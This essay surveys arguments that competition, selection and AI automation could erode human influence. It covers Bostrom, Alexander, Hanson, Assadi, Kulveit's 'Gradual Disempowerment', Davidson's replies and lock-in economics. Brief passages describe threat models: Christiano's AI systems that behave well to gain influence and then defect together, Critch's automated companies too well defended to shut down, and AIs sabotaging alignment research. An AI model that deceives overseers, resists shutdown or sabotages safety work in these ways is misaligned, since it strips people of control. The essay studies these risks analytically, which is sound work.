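Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can spare the energy to grow. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Auditors might inspect a mind's abilities directly, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. And a display that uses up resources need not be worth anything in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for instance, competed for status by destroying large amounts of their own wealth in public.

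### Taxing the winners

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic". They could lose the competition without dying out if they kept their property while their share of the world's wealth shrank, like the communities with long holidays. He doubts that stronger competitors would leave them alone forever. Even if the eudaemonic minds were left alone, he would consider the result a disaster, because most of the resources in the universe would go to nothing worthwhile. Someone who cares more about whether good lives continue than about how many there are would find it much less alarming.

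He sees no hope of preventing the more competitive types from appearing. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine, and only a completely static society could prevent that. Also, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds so that outsourcing no longer pays more. Suppose a whole mind produces 100 and an outsourced one 120. In a country with equal numbers of each, a tax of 10 on every outsourced mind pays for a subsidy of 10 to every whole one. Both end up with 110, so neither has an advantage. But a neighbouring country with only outsourced minds produces 120 per head and can outgrow the first country or force it to give up the policy, so selection now operates between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton,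 a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such a tax in place, because it would have no outside competitors.

He considers leaving the matter to the market, where people who value whole minds could pay to keep them. But more powerful competitors might take their property, directly or by influencing governments. The eudaemonic minds, or their descendants, might also come to want other things. The survival of such minds is also a public good, so even if a million people wanted it, each could leave the others to pay.

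A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces. Bostrom warns that creating one could raise the risk of permanent worldwide oppression. He argues only that nobody can confidently rule out his two scenarios, not that either is likely.

### Moloch and the ems

The blogger Scott Alexander brought this reasoning to a wider audience in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander uses Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for whatever makes people give up things they value to keep up with competitors. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi counts fourteen examples in the essay, including fishermen who cannot agree to use filters that would benefit them all.

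In one of Alexander's examples, rats live on an island with so much food that they have time for art. They breed until food runs short. Rats that make no art and spend more time looking for food then survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Unlike the adoption game, in which each rival decides to adopt, this process requires no decisions, because art would disappear even if every artist kept making art until it died.

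Alexander also asks why the real world is so much better than the island. He suggests that people have resources to spare, that there are physical limits to what they can sacrifice, that businesses often compete by pleasing customers, and that people can coordinate. Zvi objects that pessimists about Moloch tend to assume nearly perfect competition, in which anyone who won't sacrifice everything for an advantage loses at once, while most real competition is much looser.

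Nintil, another blog, argues that Alexander's conclusion depends on people being completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. This is a good reply where people choose whether to cooperate, since a little goodwill may be enough to get them to start cooperating. It helps less in the island example, because the remaining 5% of unselfishness will also become rarer if it makes a rat even slightly less likely to survive.

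The economist Robin Hanson is less alarmed. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which emulations of human brains, or "ems", do most of the work and are so easy to copy that their wages fall close to subsistence. Hanson mostly describes this world as he might a foreign culture, and he thinks its inhabitants could have lives worth living. If competition favours ems that love their work, they may be glad of how their world turned out, even though few people today would choose it. Whether that makes the outcome acceptable depends on whose preferences should count.

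### Farming, a future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad. It excludes outcomes that the main powers could have agreed on as a compromise, and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

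One example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

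In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that no early farmers left memoirs saying what they would have preferred, but he regards the farming story as plausible in its broad outline. It supports the claim that competition can transform human life without anyone's consent, but it is weaker evidence on whether such changes are bad in the end. Farming societies eventually produced the modern world, where most people live longer and are far richer than their ancestors.

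Farming also did not last as the dominant way of life, because industry transformed it. Assadi describes two ways a future nobody chose could be more permanent. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may remain so indefinitely. Or competition may change what decision-makers value, so that even if they later gain control of events, they will choose something nobody would have wanted before.

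Digital minds could follow the second course. Programs are easy to copy and edit, and those that focus better, enjoy work more or fear failure more might multiply until the rest of their original character is gone, much as whales lost their feet. Settling space might have a similar effect. Since nothing can travel faster than light, the first group to reach a region gains a lasting advantage. Settlers who use everything they find to launch more ships could therefore outpace those who use some of it for anything else.

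### What could prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. It could, for example, assign and tax property in space so that the most single-minded settlers did not get everything. But there has never been a world government, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

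Under strong multilateral coordination, states or other powers would stop harmful competition by agreement. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They needed no outside authority, because anyone who found another boat in their place had a reason to complain. Governments did something similar on a much larger scale when they agreed to limit chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

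Powerful rivals find this harder, partly because they cannot bind their future selves. Suppose two states agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that state 60% of the disputed territory. But the territory would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Rivals could jointly build machines that enforce their treaties, but technology could also help them cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program could approve objects that contained hardly any nuclear material.

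Assadi calls the third condition strong defensive advantage. If nobody can conquer a society, it can keep an inefficient way of life without anyone else's agreement. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have been in this position before farming peoples had ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until they can no longer affect one another.

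### A lower bound

Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent. The probability of such a future is then at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first, the minimum falls to about 19%.

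Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, though he does not defend any particular number. That confidence is a little easier to reach than it sounds, since putting the three probabilities at 0.2 each gives a lower bound of 0.8%. The estimate also depends on the period considered, because a treaty or a defensive advantage could last for centuries and then fail.

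The 21% figure is also not the probability of a bad future. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition spreads forms of life that lock in bad values, and Dafoe (2022) lists it as a major risk alongside great-power war. Assadi argues that this could amount to an existential catastrophe even if the future were fairly pleasant, because the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to expect the most competitive way of life to be the best. But he is wary of drawing practical conclusions, because if competition leaves decision-makers little influence, their attempts to prevent value erosion may not achieve much.

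### Can the slack last?

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to make them less competitive. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and pollutes less. He accepts that the example is controversial. Other examples include bans on genetic engineering and many people's decision to have few children or none. Political constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones. If selection were as strong as the theory requires, much of this should have disappeared, so its survival suggests that the lower bound rests on a false premise.

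Assadi gives two reasons to think the slack is temporary. The first is wealth. People can afford inefficient habits because economic growth has outpaced population growth, during a period Hanson calls the "dream time". Economic growth must eventually slow if there is a limit to how much wealth anyone can extract from fixed resources. If the population then kept growing, people would end up near subsistence again, with little to spare for anything that did not help them survive.

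The other reason is that technology now changes so quickly that the conditions for success shift before the best-adapted institutions can spread. If technology stopped changing, selection among institutions would have time to catch up.

The argument about wealth is the less certain of the two for humans. It depends on continued population growth, and richer people have tended to have fewer children. Groups with very large families, such as the Amish, could reverse this trend as their share of the population grows, but in the interview Assadi recommends a paper that disputes this prediction, and he regards the question as open. He points out that past predictions of imminent overpopulation were badly wrong. The argument is stronger for digital minds, since a small number of them could cause a population explosion, but nobody knows whether such minds will exist.

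Even intense competition might not destroy what people value. Tomasik relays an argument by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. A patient altruist would compete just as hard and use the resources to do good later. Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruism would survive, but expects it to remain a minority value because companies, states and selfish people who hope to live forever can plan ahead too. He thinks cooperation between powerful parties would do well under competition because both sides benefit, but compassion for those with nothing to offer in return might not.

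### People under pressure and their successors

The acceleration argument is about people who live through the change. A developer who must let a machine review her code to keep her job has lost some of her autonomy. Selection can change the world without reducing anyone's autonomy, as when artistic rats leave fewer descendants. Bostrom's main complaint is about the loss of conscious and worthwhile lives, and it would stand even if nobody had felt pressured. Both processes occurred as farming spread. Some hunter-gatherers had to become farmers, and others died out when farmers took their land.

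The two views also differ about the effects of slowing down. For Rosa and colleagues, the pressure comes from a society that has to keep growing and innovating to remain stable, so people would get relief if society could slow down safely. In Assadi's account, fast technological change protects uncompetitive habits, and selection has more time to act when change slows. A slowdown of a few decades would probably make little difference to selection among institutions. A permanent slowdown could give today's workers a quieter life, but the habits and institutions they valued could slowly lose ground to more competitive ones.

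## The view that people lose influence once they are not needed

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed, even if its ministers care little about them. A company that needs staff and customers has a similar reason not to treat them too badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors fear that if machines could do the work instead, such institutions would carry on, and perhaps even thrive, while taking less and less account of what people want. Competition drives this process, as it does in Assadi's account, but people could lose influence because they were no longer needed, without losing a war or leaving fewer descendants.

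### Six claims

The word "alignment" usually describes how far an AI system does what the people it should serve want. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to institutions as well, and their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
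3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

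Every society has depended on human labour and thought, so this dependence is easy to overlook. Suppose a government orders its tax office to harass the opposition. It needs hundreds of officials to carry out the order, and some of them will refuse, work slowly or tell a newspaper. This resistance makes such orders risky to give, though few constitutions list it as a safeguard. If software ran the tax office, the order could take effect the same day, unless the developers had designed the software to reject such orders.

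*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version of the argument written for a machine-learning conference, attributes the loss of human influence mainly to machines outcompeting people in almost every social role, including decision-making, art and companionship. This could happen without any AI system seeking power.

Institutions don't necessarily neglect people they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work. But pensioners vote and have relatives with jobs, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Nobody has seen how a society treats its members when hardly any of them are needed.

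### The economy

Most people earn their income by working and spend it on things they want, so companies that want the money have to supply those things. In the United States, consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, and more than half of national income goes to labour. Wages therefore give ordinary people considerable influence over what the economy produces.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, many of them new. AI may be able to learn the new tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives to adopt it:

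- **Competitive pressure.** Companies that let AI make decisions get ahead, and their rivals have to follow.
- **Scalability.** A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.
- **Governance gaps.** AI develops faster than regulators can respond, so companies adopt it before anyone has agreed on limits.
- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** If students and employers expect human work to lose its value, they spend less on training people.

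Anticipatory disinvestment can help bring about what people expect. A country that stopped training radiologists because AI would soon replace them would end up needing the AI, even if it turned out worse than promised.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, all of which goes to human households. The economy then grows tenfold, but household income only doubles, because automated companies keep the rest and spend it on more machines. Households now have 200 of the 1,000, so they are twice as rich, but their spending directs only a fifth of the economy. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can't get what they need. If the automated companies bid up the price of land and energy until the cost of living tripled, the same households could buy a third less than before the boom.

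This example doesn't mention who owns the automated companies, and critics of the paper think that ownership makes all the difference.

### Culture

People make songs, customs and beliefs, pass them on and live by them. This limits how harmful a culture can become, because a belief that leads its followers to starve will not last long. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of the paper but calls this a great point. Until now, he writes, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI does the work, that limit disappears.

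AI can already write a song, choose who hears it and discuss it with the listener. As AI systems take over more of this work, ideas may spread because they suit the systems that produce and select them, whether or not they are good for people.

With relative disempowerment, people might have better entertainment than ever but little influence over what their society admires or believes. With absolute disempowerment, the culture would work against them, and might persuade them that humanity should make way for machines, a view known as successionism. Davidson grants that promoting even human extinction would no longer put a group at an economic disadvantage. He expects such ideas to fail anyway, because people have a strong instinct to stay alive and, in his view, will still have most of the money.

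### The state

A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and enough public consent to avoid a revolt. AI companies could pay the taxes, and automated police and armed forces could make a revolt hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, until human decisions come to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

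Citizens of a relatively disempowered country might still hold elections and receive excellent public services, but their representatives would choose between options that machines had prepared and few people could understand. If disempowerment were absolute, the state would have no reason to look after its people, and they could not force it to. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

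Formal authority is therefore a poor guide to who has influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal). Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose this influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A parliament that passes whatever its software drafts might score very low, but the loss would not be permanent if it could hire human drafters next year.

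### How trouble spreads

If AI takes people's jobs, the obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The government would then depend on those companies for revenue and have a strong reason to please them. The companies could spend profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and a later government might cut the payments with voters' approval. An economic failure could thus spread to politics and culture and then make the economy worse.

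How much influence people lose depends on how strongly losses in the economy and politics reinforce each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss in either system causes a loss half as large in the other. They then lose 5 points in politics, another 2.5 in the economy, another 1.25 in politics, and so on. The losses keep shrinking, and the total for the economy comes to about 13.3 points. If each loss caused an equally large one in the other system, the decline would continue until people had no influence left.

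The feedback could also work in people's favour. For example, voters could respond to falling wages by electing a government that restores their incomes. Davidson asks why the economy, culture and state, which all start out serving people fairly well, would not keep one another doing so. Kulveit and colleagues show how a decline could reinforce itself, but nobody has measured whether it would.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a simpler model without this feedback. In it, capable AI displaces workers, who then lose their autonomy because they can't afford to live. The paper suggests managing AI's entry into society and making sure people's needs are met. These measures would be enough if AI didn't also change the state, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the state that pays the benefits becomes less dependent on the people who receive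 them.

### Pressed or bypassed

The acceleration argument and the gradual disempowerment view can both start from an adoption race, but they predict different effects on people. In the acceleration argument, an employer presses the code reviewer to adapt because she is the bottleneck. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once her employer no longer needs anyone to read the code. Nobody presses her then, and she may have more free time than ever, but her employer no longer has to bargain with her and her government no longer needs her taxes. With a decent income, she could keep most of her personal autonomy while her society lost its collective autonomy.

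Employers have a reason to press people for as long as they are the bottleneck and to bypass them afterwards, so the same person might experience both. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, describes a possible stage in between. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people were still nominally doing it.

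### Related accounts

Christiano's influential earlier account, *What failure looks like* (2019), starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade someone to vote for a candidate more easily than it can teach a machine to help him work out whether the candidate would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap, so a society that relies on it gets more and more of what it can measure. Police forces, for example, might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, and investors might believe that their money was changing the world because their advisers were good at convincing them.

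The software company that measured its engineers by merged pull requests could correct its mistake by choosing a better measure. Paul Christiano expects people to make such corrections for a while, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to fix. In his account, people may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer, and countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

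Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour is the best way to get it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of these systems could stop cooperating at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't assume that AI systems seek influence.

A 2021 essay by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, shifted attention from individual AI systems to the economy that connects them. It describes "multipolar" failure, meaning failure in a world with many powerful AI systems. In his story of a "production web", companies hand their management to AI, and the most automated ones do best. They trade increasingly with one another, and their human directors lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people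 are certain the companies are a threat, they are too well defended, and too important to people's basic needs, to shut down. Nobody steers this process. If one company held back, another would take its place, so it would not be enough for each company's AI to obey that company.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about AI and national security, but it includes a passage on the "erosion of control". It argues that people hand one decision after another to AI systems because those who refuse fall behind, and that once society relies on the systems, it can't easily take the decisions back. This resembles the sixth premise of the acceleration argument, except that it involves dependence on machines rather than changes to people.

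*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes its title from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their people. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago argues that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very rich actors can develop it and a few of them will control it. He argues that these actors will then lose their incentive to invest in people. He expected this outcome to become irreversible within one to five years of AI surpassing people at most economic work.

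Norway has a lot of oil and looks after its citizens well, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. If AI is like oil in this respect, the quality of a country's institutions when AI arrives could matter a great deal. By the same comparison, the intelligence curse by itself would leave a small group of people in charge, because oil money keeps rulers in power and doesn't replace them.

### Davidson's objection

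Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He finds the theory useful for thinking about those two risks but doubts that it identifies a third risk.

Davidson's economic argument is that if people can't earn wages, income will go to whoever owns capital, and by default the owners will be human. They won't need business skill, because AI can invest for them. Even if AI systems were paid, their wages might fall close to subsistence, like those of Hanson's ems, and leave them little to save. Governments could also tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. In the example of the economy that grew tenfold, Davidson would say that human shareholders own the other four-fifths, so humanity would keep its influence even though most people would have lost theirs.

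The leaders of the main AI powers and companies are a small group, perhaps dozens of people. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it where events are heading and get a truthful answer. Davidson can't see why they would keep competing until they all lost control. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

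He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that the most distinctive version of the scenario may be unstable. That version requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. During that time, millions of AIs could be working on alignment research. If they are aligned enough to make progress, alignment should keep improving, and if they sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

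### The replies

Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "alignment" means. He wrote that the scenario doesn't require misaligned AI if alignment means doing what the developer wants and resolving conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, but it does if alignment means something as demanding as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson found this helpful but still disagreed. If AI did what its developers wanted, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does about power-seeking AI.

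**Property rights.** Owners keep their shares only while a state enforces their claim. Kulveit argues that both property and taxation would therefore make people more dependent on the state. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author answered that workers who lose their savings today can go on earning, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. He added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter pointed out that most AI systems would face the same restrictions, and Davidson took this as further evidence that power would end up with the few people who could invest. Davidson seems to be right about this.

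Davidson expects people to control culture by choosing what to consume. He thinks those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who flourish. Kulveit thinks this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that harmful ideas had mostly reduced Musk's power. But owners may not care what the content does to its audience, since, as the co-author noted, shareholders in a company that makes its money from clicks will want clicks.

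**Loyalty to institutions.** Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, not the people who hold office. Officials and citizens would both resist AI loyal to a president personally, because it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. AI loyal to the state would leave the state's leaders approving decisions they had not made. Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, or why the AI wouldn't pursue the state's declared purpose of protecting its people. Christiano's example of a police force suggests one answer. The force's declared purpose is to prevent crime, but a system trained on what the force rewards could learn to suppress complaints.

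Another co-author thought that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it likes with his domain. Rivals who cared about the longer term would have to match the power he gained, or they might not last long enough for their patience to matter. And if safe AI performed much worse than unsafe AI, companies might know how to build aligned systems and still not use them. In Davidson's terms, that would be misalignment.

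Davidson also tried to make the best case for the theory himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products based on their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. People who profit from giving AI more freedom adopt beliefs that justify it, while those who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

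At the other extreme, Zvi writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the baseline outcome is for humans to lose power gradually, unless something more dramatic happens first. He expects this even if developers solve alignment to a given user, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

The disagreement about whether some people would keep power matters a good deal to whether the loss of influence would be permanent, since even a small ruling group could change its mind, but it matters less to everyone outside that group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a single score for human agency doesn't show how influence is distributed, and a world ruled by fifty people could score high.

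### How kings lost their power

Kulveit used the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, to show that income can belong to someone in name only. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these duties and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in what they collect or how the government uses it. People might one day own an automated economy in name only, too.

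A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power through a slow, peaceful process. Charles I defied Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. James II also defied Parliament and lost his throne to a king who accepted more limits. The American colonies freed themselves by revolution, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. By this analogy, AI would seize some countries violently and the rest would surrender, which is closer to a conventional takeover.

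The same commenter saw some truth in the gradual version. Since most people were commoners, so were most of the best writers, and they sometimes persuaded the aristocrats who read them. The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's opinions because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI might similarly persuade people to give up power. But AI could also make wit abundant. Even if only 1% of the AI systems producing culture favored humanity, their work might be nearly as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred.

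Another comment attributed the decline of kings to the loss of their medieval role, which was to settle disputes between lords. The lords could remove a king who became too unpopular, but once kings had enough power to rule without them, the old justification for having a king was gone. This explanation is the closest to Kulveit and colleagues' theory, because in it kings stopped being useful before they lost power. The history fits a gradual loss of function, but with violent episodes in which the kings' opponents had soldiers and money of their own.

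### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks a loss of power on this scale would also meet resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without much opposition.

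People have often fought back against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. Psychologists have also found that when people feel someone is taking away a freedom they value, they often become determined to get it back.

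Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it, so the conflict could be between two large political blocs. He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. In what he calls a "social singularity", the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how it develops, or even prevent it.

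These examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work AI can do just as well costs their employer very little. Automated police would also lack the hesitation that human police sometimes show before using force on a crowd. Resistance would therefore be most effective while people are still needed. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then the protesters might have lost most of their leverage.

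People may also get less warning than the word "gradual" suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives conditions under which steady progress in AI replaces workers slowly or all at once. Companies that do best with a mixture of people and machines reduce the human share gradually. Where mixing works badly, some companies use only people and others only machines, and the all-human companies can disappear suddenly. Suppose all-human companies make a product for $10 a unit, while automated companies need $12 but cut their costs by 50 cents a year. The all-human companies lose no customers for four years. In the fifth, the automated companies can sell at $9.50, and the all-human companies go out of business. This weakens Davidson's hope of dealing with problems as they emerge, at least in industries where mixing works badly.

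Loss of influence is also hard to detect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists warning signs such as scheming, deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, but an obedient AI that made its users unnecessary might show none of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could lead people to give up authority before anyone notices those losses. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and it suggests tracking human control over time.

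One could, for example, record how often officers or code reviewers overrule the software they supervise. At the software company, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. They may have stopped exercising judgment, or the code may have needed fewer corrections, and a count of approvals can't distinguish between the two. A better test would be to plant errors and see whether the reviewers still catch them.

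## Takeover, permanent rule and other routes to lock-in

In the adoption game, two rivals who have both adopted a technology get 40 each, but would get 50 if both gave it up. The race can last as long as they distrust each other, but an agreement that both could check would end it at once. It becomes permanent only if something else changes too. Going back may become so difficult that people don't do it even when they all want to, or the people who want to go back may lose the power to decide.

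### How a small lead becomes permanent

Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience and others build compatible products. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur worked out how this affects a market. He imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side happens to attract clearly more drivers, the rest join them. Nobody can predict which side will win, since the outcome might depend on a dog running into the road, and the winning side may not be the better one.

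His model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. People choose one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and they cannot wait. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example. Before anyone has adopted either technology, each person's favourite is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 8. Each adopter then adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose.

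At first each person picks her favourite, so the lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses. But if A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B are better off choosing A, and everyone picks it from then on. On average, it takes 441 adopters for one technology to get that far ahead (21 × 21, by the standard formula for coin tosses). If A gets there after exactly that many, 231 people have adopted it and 210 have adopted B. The table shows the choice for someone who prefers B.

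| Adopters of A and B so far | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 115 and 105 | 19.5 | 20.5 | B |
| 231 and 210 | 31.1 | 31.0 | A |
| 331 and 210 | 41.1 | 31.0 | A |

The outcome is already settled when the market is split 52% to 48%, though an observer would probably see healthy competition. At that point, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would win an adopter back to B. A hundred adopters later, it would have to be more than 10. Arthur concludes that small subsidies stop working after lock-in, while a large enough one may drive out the other technology instead. He also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption run out.

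In another version, everyone has the same preferences and the group still does badly. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further adopter. B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3 with each further adopter. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her, because B never gets the adopters who would improve it. The first 100 people receive 1,495 in total, but would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

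Each adopter in this model helps everyone who later makes the same choice, and nobody is competing. In a race, an adopter makes her rival worse off. Competition can therefore push people into adopting a technology, and increasing returns can keep them using it after the competition ends.

### Would somebody see it coming?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think markets usually avoid such mistakes. They argue that if B has an owner who recognizes its potential, he can sell it cheaply at first and charge more later. In the example, he would have to pay the first adopter 6 to make up for not choosing A, the second 5.7, and so on, for a total of 63 over the first twenty. After that, B would be attractive without any payment. If he charged later customers everything they gained by choosing B, he would have recovered the 63 by the forty-first adopter.

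Puffert replies that people often can't tell in advance which technology will improve more. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) finds that rational expectations about what others will choose can even strengthen the tendency to lock in. Many alternatives to a new technology also have no owner. For example, nobody owns the practice of colleagues reading one another's code, so no company would profit by paying firms to keep it.

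Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that keeping an inferior technology is not inefficient if replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. They may be right about efficiency, but the acceleration argument is about autonomy. The residents of a city built around cars may be sensible not to rebuild it, even if they would have chosen a different city at the start.

### The typewriter keyboard

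The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but by 1880 there were only about 5,000 in the United States. Rivals soon made typewriters without typebars, some with a more sensible layout.

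When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines with the layout that trained typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it disappeared.

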